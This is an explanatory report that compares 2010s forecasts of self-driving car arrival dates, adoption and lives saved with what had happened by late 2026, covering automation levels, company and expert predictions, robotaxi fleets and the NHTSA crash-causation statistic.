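# How well did the promises made for self-driving cars predict what happened?

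## What is a self-driving car, and what counts as keeping a promise about one?

A self-driving car is a car whose software does the driving. During the 2010s, companies, public officials and researchers said that such cars would be common by about 2020 and would prevent most road deaths. In late 2026, driverless taxis carry the public in several American cities, and overall they crash less often per mile than human drivers. But people still drive nearly all the miles traveled on American roads. To judge the promises, we need to know what kind of car each speaker meant and what they promised about it.

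### Levels of automation

The usual terms for self-driving cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where software can drive on any road a human could.

At Level 2, the software both steers and controls the speed, but a human must supervise constantly and take over at once when something goes wrong. Motorway assistants such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way, and are available in cars anyone can buy. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The main example is the robotaxi, a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers. The best-known fleet belongs to Waymo, a company that grew out of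 Google. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may call on the person in the driver's seat to take over, are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

SAE illustrates the difference with a car whose faulty brake pulls it to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the human has to notice the drift and either correct it or switch the feature off. At Level 4, the software detects the problem, corrects the car's position and keeps driving in a reduced mode until the car can stop safely.

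A level describes how the manufacturer intends the driver and the system to divide the work, not how well they do it. In SAE's terms, a driver who stops watching the road while using an assistant is still the driver. A Level 2 system that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2, because the driver must keep supervising it. One car can also have features at different levels, such as a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking feature. For that reason, *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, applies the levels to features rather than to whole vehicles. A company can therefore sell millions of "self-driving" features without putting any driverless cars on the road.

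Every Level 4 car has an operating area (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it to drive in. The area can be very small. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. That vehicle and a taxi that covers a whole city day and night are both at Level 4 if they never need a human to step in. People can therefore tell very little about how much "Level 4 by 2020" promises until the speaker names the operating area.

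### Safety drivers, rider-only miles and remote assistance

Companies first test their cars with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits in the car and takes over when needed. Reports of these tests have often failed to distinguish cars with a safety driver from driverless ones. When Google made its project public in October 2010, its cars had covered 140,000 miles in California. The project's leader, Sebastian Thrun, wrote that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel (AP, *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers*, 2010). The robotics website Robohub nevertheless ran the news under the headline *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) reported that the cars had driven a little over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, and that the 140,000 miles included slight human help.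 This report calls a car driverless only if no human is at the wheel or supervising from the seat, so none of those miles was driverless.

The industry has a better term for such miles, "rider-only", which Waymo (2022) uses for a service with no one behind the wheel. Rider-only miles are those a car covers with no human driver in it, with or without passengers. They are the fairest test of the software, because a safety driver may prevent crashes that would have happened without one. Data on them are scarce, because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was in the car. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

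A driverless car may still get help from people. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere help a car through a confusing scene without steering it. SAE International describes a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. In another example, a car meets unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a new path around them. In both cases the software still does all the driving. If the person elsewhere steers or brakes in real time, SAE calls that remote driving and does not count it as automation. A promise of cars with nobody in the driver's seat is therefore weaker than a promise of cars that need no staff.

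### From the desert races to Phoenix

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started 15 robot vehicles on a 142-mile desert course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, for a prize of $1 million. The best of them covered 7.5 miles, and nobody won (DARPA, 2014). In the second race, in 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry came first in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Two years later six of 11 teams completed a course through a mock city with moving traffic, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won. In 2009 Google began its project with Thrun, a Stanford professor, and Chris Urmson, who had played a key part in Carnegie Mellon's teams. According to Waymo, the project's first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption in Toyota Priuses. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin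 in a small Google car that needed no driver and had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. The project then became a separate company, Waymo, which launched a taxi service in the Phoenix area in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, according to the technology magazine New Atlas. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service there to the general public, the first of its kind (Waymo, 2020).

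### US road deaths and miles driven

Any claim about lives saved has to be measured against the number of people who already die on the roads. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles that year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one for roughly every 91 million miles.

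The newest figures cover January to June 2026. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths. The Federal Highway Administration counts 1,643.6 billion miles driven, so the rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. It was 1.05 in the first half of 2025, which is the proper comparison because the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

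These national totals change a lot for reasons unrelated to self-driving cars, so they can't be used to judge a promise of fewer deaths. By NHTSA's yearly count, deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 43,230 in 2021, with a jump during the pandemic, and then fell by about 6,600 in four years. Driverless cars can have contributed almost nothing to that fall. According to IIHS, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places, or roughly 4,400 times as many.

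Deaths are so rare per mile that evidence about them builds up slowly. At the 2025 national average, human drivers would be expected to have about half a death in 50 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance might be much safer than human drivers, or about as safe and slightly lucky. Most safety comparisons therefore use less severe crashes, which are far more common.

### Four claims in one promise

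A typical promise about self-driving cars bundled together four claims, and each needs its own check.

- **An arrival date.** The difficulty lies in what counts as arrival. For Waymo it could be the ride in Austin in 2015, the opening of the taxi service with safety drivers in 2018, or the summer of 2019, when a few hundred chosen riders began to travel without safety drivers under an agreement not to talk about it, as Bloomberg News reported in *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). It could also be the public opening of October 2020. The last is the most sensible test for a promise about robotaxis, since it is the first date on which an ordinary person could use one. A promise that people would own such cars needs a different test.
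- **A scale.** The useful measure is the adoption share, the fraction of all miles driven that self-driving cars drive. The number of cars is a poorer guide, because a taxi may cover many times the distance of a family car.
- **A safety level per mile.** This claim compares self-driving cars with human drivers, and it means little unless both drive in similar places and the comparison counts the same kinds of crash on each side.
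- **A number of lives saved.** This follows from the scale and the safety level, together with the baseline of deaths.

The last of these is a simple product:

lives saved per year = road deaths per year × adoption share × reduction in deaths per mile

The formula assumes that the miles self-driving cars take over are as dangerous as the average mile. That may be wrong, since a taxi on slow city streets replaces different driving from a car on a rural highway at night. But the formula is good enough to show how the claims relate to each other.

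A hypothetical company promised in 2015 that it would open a driverless taxi service in 2020. It also promised that its cars would drive 10% of American miles by 2025 and have 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. From a baseline of 36,640 deaths, that would save about 2,900 lives in 2025. In this example, the service opened a year late, and the cars were as safe as promised but drove only 0.1% of the miles.

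| Claim | Promised | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 2020 | 2021 | One year late |
| Adoption share in 2025 | 10% | 0.1% | Too high by a factor of 100 |
| Deaths per mile, against human drivers | 80% fewer | 80% fewer | Right |
| Lives saved in 2025 | About 2,900 | About 29 | Too high by a factor of 100 |

The company was right about the engineering and nearly right about the date, but it saved only one life for every hundred it had promised to save. The shortfall is entirely due to scale. The 80% that supporters quote and the 29 lives that critics quote are both accurate figures for the same fleet.

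Real statements often contained only one of the four claims. Thrun, who lost a close friend to a car accident when he was 18, said in a 2011 talk that he had dedicated his life to saving a million people a year (Los Angeles Times, *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun*, 2011). That is about 27 times the number who die on American roads each year, so the aim only makes sense for the whole world. He said that this personal mission had not yet succeeded. The aim didn't include a date, a share of miles or a crash rate, so nobody can say when it has failed.

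### Targets, forecasts and conditional estimates

The kind of statement also matters. "We will launch in 2020" is a company target, a statement of what the company means to do. It is easy to score, because the company either launches by then or does not. But a missed target does not prove that anyone inside the company believed in it, since managers may set a date they think unlikely in order to hurry their engineers or interest investors. Outsiders can still use a long run of misses to judge how far to discount the next date from the same source. Some targets have no date. When Waymo launched its taxi service in 2018, it said that it meant to remove the safety drivers eventually, according to New Atlas. It did so for the public in 2020, but it could have waited until 2030 and still kept its word.

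An independent forecast comes from someone who does not sell the cars and who says what will probably happen, whether or not they want it to. It should be judged by its accuracy, but when the forecaster gives a probability, one result is little evidence of accuracy. If someone gives driverless taxis a 30% chance of opening by 2020 and they do open, that does not make the forecast a mistake. We would need many such forecasts to check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

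Forecasts by insiders are harder to classify because insiders know more than outsiders and also have more to gain. In October 2010 Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub. He was correct, since the public driverless service in Phoenix opened ten years later. But his forecast was cautious. It gave no latest date, so it would also have been correct if the first service had opened in 2060.

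A conditional estimate has the form "if 90% of cars were self-driving, this many lives would be saved". It is not a forecast of when, or whether, the 90% will come about. Using the invented company's safety figure, and reading the 90% as a share of miles, the formula gives 36,640 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 26,400 lives a year. Testing that figure means asking whether an 80% reduction is realistic, and whether it would still hold once the cars drove in snow, on rural roads and everywhere else that a small operating area leaves out. The cars' failure to spread does not refute it. But if someone drops the "if" and writes "self-driving cars will save 26,000 lives a year", the statement becomes a forecast about adoption as well as safety, which the person who did the original calculation may never have made.

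## When were self-driving cars supposed to arrive, and when did they?

The first driverless taxi service open to the public started near Phoenix in October 2020, less than a year after the date the head of Google's project had set as a personal goal. Promises that went beyond a single local service were far less accurate. National fleets, robotaxis by the million and driverless cars for sale all missed their promised dates, and most have still not appeared.

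The table lists 12 dated forecasts. If the speaker meant driverless cars in general, the opening near Phoenix counts as the arrival. If the promise was more specific, such as a car people could buy or a certain number of taxis, only the fulfillment of that promise counts. For promises still unmet, the error is measured to December 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | What happened | Error in years | Error in scale |
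|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | People can "experience" the cars within five years | 2017 | Public service near Phoenix, October 2020 | 3 late | No scale given |
| Brin, same day | Commercially available within a decade | 2022 | Same service, 2020 | None | No scale given |
| Chris Urmson, Google, October 2015 | A car to buy in about four years | 2019 | Still only taxis in January 2026 | More than 6 late | No scale given |
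| Most car executives, 2015 | A commercial self-driving car is a decade or more away | 2025 or later | Taxis in 2020, no car to buy by January 2026 | 5 too cautious for taxis, none for sales | No scale given |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Never launched | About 5 late so far | High volume promised, none in service |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Human drivers still give most rides | About 5 late so far | Far too high |
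| Zimmer, same essay | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | It did not | About 1 late so far | Far too high |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | An owner's car did it under supervision, January 2026 | 8 late | One car promised, one delivered |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis launch at scale in big cities | 2019 | A limited service, since closed | About 7 late so far | Far too high |
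| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, January 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 or later | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | 8 too cautious | No scale given |
| Brooks, same list | No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | 2025 or later | Ten cities in 2026 | None | About right |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020 | About 6 late so far | A million promised, none delivered |

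Nine of these forecasts set a deadline, and only Brin's "within a decade" came true on time. Two came true late, by three and eight years, and the other six had not come true by the start of 2026. Of the three forecasts that gave an earliest date, one was right, one was right about car sales but wrong about taxis, and one was wrong. Such forecasts are easier to get right, because only an early arrival can prove them wrong.

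A larger sample shows the same pattern. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces a 2017 list of 20 predictions by senior executives. Brooks found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late. Brooks does not count a taxi as self-driving if remote staff can assist it, so a more lenient judge might have counted a few of the predictions as correct.

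### Google's goals

Brin made both forecasts when the governor of California visited Google to sign a law allowing tests of the cars. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), he said you could "count on one hand" the number of years before people could "experience this". He said Google's staff would try the cars within a year, and the public would get them "several years after that".

The public opening near Phoenix came three years later than the five-year forecast predicted, or two years later if the rides Waymo gave to selected people in 2019 count. Three years is a modest error given the state of the cars in 2012. Brin also said that they had then covered only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, and that the software still handed control to the driver at roadworks.

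Urmson's forecast is less solid than it looks in the table. In July 2015 Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) gave his "self-professed motivation" as making sure that his 11-year-old son did not get a driving licence in four and a half years, which points to the start of 2020. That October Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Asked when people could buy such a car, he "indicated a four-year time horizon", but that is the reporter's wording, and the four years may only be the gap between the boy's age, by then 12, and the Californian driving age of 16. Urmson had also said in July that Google was still working out how to bring the cars to market and might share them rather than sell them, so there is little reason to think he firmly expected sales in 2019. As a goal for getting about without a licence,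 early 2020 was about nine months too early for people near Phoenix and several years too early for almost everyone else.

### Ford, General Motors and Lyft

Fortune reported in October 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was at least ten years away. Ten months later, Ford announced one for 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) described that date as in line with most of the industry. If both accounts are right, the industry halved its expected wait in under a year. The older estimate was better for cars that people could buy. The newer one was close for taxis, although it was Waymo, not Ford, that had a driverless service open to the public by 2021.

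Ford's press release, which Electrek reprinted, said the company intended to put a Level 4 vehicle into commercial service in 2021, in high volume, as a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The headline of Durbin (2016), *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, presented this intention as a prediction, though the article explained that taxis would come first and sales to consumers later. Neither version named an operating area, so Ford could have kept its Level 4 promise with cars confined to a single business park. The promise of high volume would have been harder to meet that way. Ford expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016, and the taxi never went into service.

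General Motors went further in 2017, telling investors to expect a "commercial launch at scale" in big cities in 2019, with no human backup driver, according to AP. The executives did not name the cities or say how many cars they would run. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quoted a condition from Dan Ammann, then the company's president: "If we continue on our current rate of change". This meant the company could later say that the rate of change had slowed. People who heard the forecast could not check the rate for themselves, and they mainly took away the year. GM's subsidiary Cruise did eventually run a regular driverless service in San Francisco, which Brooks credits as the first in the downtown of a major city. GM suspended it in late 2023 and disbanded Cruise a year later.

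Lyft, which arranges rides through a phone app, had the most ambitious forecast about scale. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer wrote that self-driving fleets would provide most of the company's rides across the country within five years. He argued that fleets would beat privately owned robotaxis because few owners would want to rent their cars to strangers. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reported that Lyft expected self-driving cars to run on fixed routes as early as 2017, to run on changeable routes at under 25 miles an hour from 2018, and to provide all its rides within ten years.

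Readers could use those steps to check the forecast long before 2021. At the end of 2018, even Waymo had a safety driver in every taxi, so a driverless majority three years later looked very unlikely. The ten-year deadline for all rides passed in September 2026.

Zimmer's second forecast was that private car ownership would "all-but end in major U.S. cities" by 2025. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, reported that personal car ownership would come to an end, without limiting the claim to major cities. Even the narrower claim was wrong, since Waymo ran taxis in only five American cities at the end of 2025.

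### Musk's moving date

Musk has made more dated forecasts about self-driving cars than anyone else in this report. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists those from 2013 to 2019, and the wait Musk predicted hardly shrank over that period.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | "90 per cent of miles driven" | 3 years |
| June 2015 | Full self-driving | 3 years |
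| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About 2 years |
| April 2017 | Owners can sleep at the wheel | About 2 years |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | 1 year |
| February 2019 | Owners can sleep until they arrive | Nearly 2 years |

In the first entry, Musk seems to have meant that a car could handle 90% of its own driving, not that self-driving cars would make up 90% of all traffic. That is a much smaller claim, and closer to describing a good motorway assistant. The later entries all describe a car that needs no supervision. If the date he gave in June 2015 had been right, that car would have arrived by June 2018. By then he had moved the date to 2019, and soon afterwards he moved it to 2020.

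The best-known promise came on a conference call in October 2016. Brown recalls in *Hands at 10 and 2* that Musk said every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5, and that by the end of 2017 a car would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch, including the charger". Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016) ran the headline that a Tesla "will drive across the country", but Musk's own words were "I feel pretty good about this goal". On the same call, Fortune (2016) reported, he said that validating the software and winning regulatory approval would take "some time in the future". He was therefore promising a demonstration drive by the end of 2017, not driverless cars for customers, and Tesla did not deliver the drive.

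Tesla owners took more than eight years to make the coast-to-coast drive Musk had promised. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes how David Moss's car drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without his intervening. In January 2026, Alex Roy and two companions covered the route Musk had named, from Los Angeles to New York. Hurd's *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (2026) reports that their Model S drove 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, through snow squalls, and that the software switched off only once, when Roy accidentally touched the wheel. The result is impressive for a Level 2 system, but the people in the car supervised throughout, and the car dated from 2024, so the trip doesn't show that Tesla's 2016 hardware could have done it.

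In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", though he added that regulators would not approve them everywhere. The figure was less absurd than it sounds because Tesla planned to turn cars that customers already owned into taxis by updating their software. The fleet could therefore appear almost at once, but only if the software worked without supervision. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no robotaxi fleet.

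Tesla finally opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat, by Brooks's account. That October, Musk said Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he lowered the target to about 60, double the existing fleet. He also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, and Tesla reached none of them in time. A year later it was running driverless taxis in Miami, Dallas and Houston. Musk's delays have therefore shrunk from several years to less than one, at least for individual cities.

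### Brooks and the case for caution

Brooks, who built robots at MIT and founded the company Rethink Robotics, published his own forecasts, with dates, on 1 January 2018. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he did so because he saw "an immense amount of hype" leading the public to false hopes and fears, including the fear that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. He promised to grade his forecasts every January until 2050.

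Most of his entries on self-driving cars give the earliest year something could happen. A restricted taxi service, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2021. Ten major cities would have such services no earlier than 2025, and half of the country's 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. He gave 2032 for a service that picked people up and dropped them off wherever they liked, even within a restricted area of one major city.

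He has predicted the spread of the cars better than anyone else in the table. Waymo was in five cities at the start of 2026 and more than ten by July, so it reached ten cities one year after the earliest date he allowed. He also expected the same cars to work with human drivers at other times, which did not happen. The next forecast will be wrong only if Waymo is in 50 of the biggest cities by the end of 2027, and it is in 14 cities so far.

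He was too cautious about what the cars could do. He concedes that by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. The restricted service also arrived a few months before his earliest date for it, if the Phoenix area counts as a major city.

However, Brooks does not fully accept the miss, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, which he thinks falls short of what Level 4 promised. SAE's definitions allow such help. His objection would be stronger if the cars needed help constantly, and he writes that people believe they need it every few miles. The rate in California appears to be far lower. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one about every 206 miles.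 That count may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving. Even so, it makes it unlikely that the cars need help every few miles, so the eight-year error should stand.

Brooks may have repeated the mistake with Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Within ten months Tesla was carrying passengers in seven cities with no supervisor in the car.

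The enthusiasts were more wrong than the sceptics. Brooks misjudged when one company would master one city, while Musk, Zimmer and the carmakers wrongly predicted that the technology would transform national transport within a few years. People who planned their careers or cities around those predictions would have lost far more than people who relied on Brooks's.

### What is on the road in late 2026

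Waymo is by far the largest American operator. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities. "Open" can mean different levels of access. In Houston and Dallas, Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in February and let anyone book from August. It has also announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

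The company does not publish its fleet figures for each city, but Bloomberg has estimated them. Herger (2026) reproduces the estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* and counts 13 metropolitan areas rather than 14 cities.

| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Operating area in square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 860 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 |
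| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 390 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 260 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 130 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 150 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 155 |
| Denver | Dozens | 155 |

These add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in California. That total is consistent with the roughly 4,000 that Stumpf gave in October in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

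California also has the best public count of rides, because the state's utilities commission collects it. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, Hubbard reports. That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides over the whole third quarter fell 3% from the quarter before, during a summer in which Waymo kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months. Miles rose 18% in the same quarter, but the car had no passenger for 47.9% of them, so counting miles makes the service look more successful than counting rides does. Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles across its five longest-running areas by the end of June.

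Tesla's service is real but much smaller. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors. On 3 September Tesla announced that its cars had driven one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That increase averages roughly 15,000 miles a day, about what 90 Waymo cars drive in California if Bloomberg's estimates of around 170 miles a day per car are right. On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's taxis run with no employee on board, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese news item *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026).

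Zoox, by contrast, uses vehicles with no steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied to the company, Brooks writes. Outside the United States, Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Driverless trucks have also started work. The software company Samsara is extending its safety and record-keeping tools to trucks from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI, according to a December 2026 headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

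### Why the same years look like both success and failure

A driverless taxi service existed two months before the end of 2020, so a 2015 forecast that one would exist by the end of that year would have been right. A 2015 forecast that most rides would be driverless by then would have been too high by a factor of thousands, and would still be too high by a factor of thousands today.

If Waymo's cars elsewhere drive as far as those in California, the whole fleet covers about 250 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3,324 billion miles a year, so Waymo's share is around 0.008%, or one mile in every 13,000. Almost half of Waymo's miles may have no passenger. Its share would have to double about 13 times to reach half of all miles.

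A company can launch a self-driving service by succeeding in one place that it chooses, as Waymo did in the Phoenix area. For self-driving cars to provide most rides, they must work almost everywhere, including the places companies would leave until last, and there must be enough cars to serve those places. Many people in the 2010s expected this to follow the first service within a year or two. Zimmer's timetable allowed four years, with the first routes in 2017 and most rides by 2021.

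Brooks cites estimates that the Waymo fleet had about 1,840 cars in August 2025, which means it took roughly a year to double. At that pace, another 13 doublings would take about 13 years. If the fleet instead grew at the rate Californian rides did in the year to September, they would take more than 20. Few technologies keep up their early growth for that long, so both figures are probably too short unless something changes.

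Waymo plans to grow faster, to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, Stumpf reports, citing a Semafor story based on people familiar with the plans. The company has kept its short-term promises so far. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it said it would. It then named five more cities for 2026, opened all five, and also added Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But those were promises to start service in a city within about a year, which a company can do with a few dozen cars. The new targets are about scale, where the forecasts of the 2010s were most wrong. To meet the 2026 target, Waymo had to double its fleet in ten weeks, after doubling it only once in the preceding year.

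## Where did the forecasts of lives saved come from?

The usual argument that self-driving cars would prevent most road deaths starts from a government survey of American crashes, in which NHTSA's investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver about 94% of the time. Many people took this to mean that human error caused 94% of crashes and that software would prevent those crashes. Forecasters then converted reductions of around 90% into numbers of lives saved, sometimes without accounting for how many self-driving cars would be on the road.

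### What the 94% measures

Congress authorised the survey in 2005, partly to help NHTSA evaluate new safety technology such as lane-departure warnings. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how investigators listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before anyone cleared it. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, examined the scene, and recorded each crash as a chain of events. The critical event comes near the end of the chain and makes the crash unavoidable, such as a car running off the edge of the road. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event. Investigators normally chose one per crash, and NHTSA accepts that the choice can be "subjective in nature".

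The 94% comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary of 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Investigators assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not identify one in the remaining 2%. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures of recognition, such as inattention, 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast, and 11% were mistakes in controlling the car. In the summary, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash.

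Some of the survey's cases show why. In one, a woman was overtaking a minivan in heavy rain when her pickup truck, whose rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left, slid into a concrete barrier. The investigators noted the tyres but chose driving too fast for the conditions, a driver error, as the critical reason. In another, a driver turned left at night across the path of a car she could not see properly because of headlight glare, and the investigators recorded a misjudged gap. But when a driver went through a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, they assigned the critical reason to the road.

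Software might not have prevented the first two crashes. A self-driving pickup with the same worn tyres would still have had to slow down for the rain, and a self-driving car making the left turn would have needed sensors that could cope with the glare. Software can also make mistakes that people don't. If it prevented every crash in the 94% but caused half as many new ones, the total would fall by 47%. The reduction could also be greater than 94%, because software might prevent some of the other crashes too. For example, a self-driving car with a good map might have stopped at the hidden sign.

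The survey is also a poor guide to deaths. It covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight where an ambulance came and at least one car or other light vehicle needed a tow. Only 0.8% of the drivers involved died, and nearly half were unhurt. Investigators mostly judged the vehicles from the outside, so they may have missed mechanical faults.

### Fagnant and Kockelman's calculation

Daniel Fagnant, then a graduate student, and Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor at the University of Texas, estimated how many lives self-driving cars would save in a single year at each of three assumed adoption levels, measured as a share of cars rather than of miles. Their estimates appeared in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013). They did not predict how fast the cars would spread. The last row of the table shows the simple formula (deaths × adoption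 × reduction) applied to their baseline of 32,367 fatal crashes a year, counting one death per crash.

| | 10% of cars | 50% of cars | 90% of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in the US | 12.7 million | 63.7 million | 114.7 million |
| Assumed crash reduction per self-driving car | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Crashes avoided per year | 211,000 | 1,880,000 | 4,220,000 |
| Lives saved per year | 1,100 | 9,600 | 21,700 |
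| Lives saved by the simple formula | 1,600 | 12,100 | 26,200 |

The crash reductions are assumptions, since nobody had driverless crash records in 2013. For the first cars, Fagnant and Kockelman started from the over 40% of fatal crashes that involved alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue, none of which affects software. They raised this to 50% to allow for fewer offences such as running red lights. They reached the 90% figure by assuming that better technology and radio links between cars would nearly eliminate human error as a main cause of crashes. They took the share of crashes due to human error from NHTSA's survey, treating the "critical reason" for a crash as its cause, which NHTSA had warned against.

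Their results are lower than the simple formula gives, mainly because they expected some road users to benefit less than others. They assumed pedestrians and cyclists would get half the safety benefit, since only one party in the crash would have the technology. They assumed motorcyclists would get a quarter, partly because about half of fatal motorcycle crashes involve no other vehicle. As a result, about a third of the deaths remain in their estimate even when 90% of cars are self-driving and each is 90% safer.

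The paper assumes that self-driving cars become safer as adoption rises, so in its estimates nine times as many cars save about 20 times as many lives. If the paper's assumptions are right, scaling the 21,700 figure down in proportion to a small early fleet would overestimate the lives saved.

The calculation also depends on how much people drive. Fagnant and Kockelman point out that if miles doubled while crashes per mile fell by 90%, total crashes would fall by 80%, not 90%. They assumed each self-driving car would travel 10% to 20% more miles than an ordinary one. They left out the further driving that emptier roads might encourage, which, according to their appendix, could raise total miles by 26% at the highest adoption level.

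The 21,700 is a conditional estimate: it applies if 90% of cars are self-driving and if each has 90% fewer crashes. It has no date. Fagnant and Kockelman called their analysis "inherently imprecise" and asked other researchers to attach dates to slow, likely and fast adoption scenarios. (The research organisation RAND later built a model that ran over specific years.)

Fagnant and Kockelman did give a date elsewhere in the paper. They took Brin's forecast that people could experience the cars by 2017, added at least five years for prices to fall, and concluded that self-driving cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025. In the journal version, *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), they wrote that the cars "may be commonplace by 2022", but added that adoption might not come so fast. A hurried reader could easily have assumed that the 21,700 lives would be saved by then.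 Even the 10% scenario would need about 3,000 times as many cars as Waymo has in late 2026.

### How the figures spread

The U.S. Department of Transportation was careful to include the adoption rate in the title of its summary of the paper, *Automated vehicles can save more than 1000 lives annually* (2015), which continues "with 10 percent market penetration". Digital Trends left the rate out of its headline, *Self-driving cars could save 20,000 American lives a year*, but explained in the article that this would take 90% adoption, or about 115 million cars.

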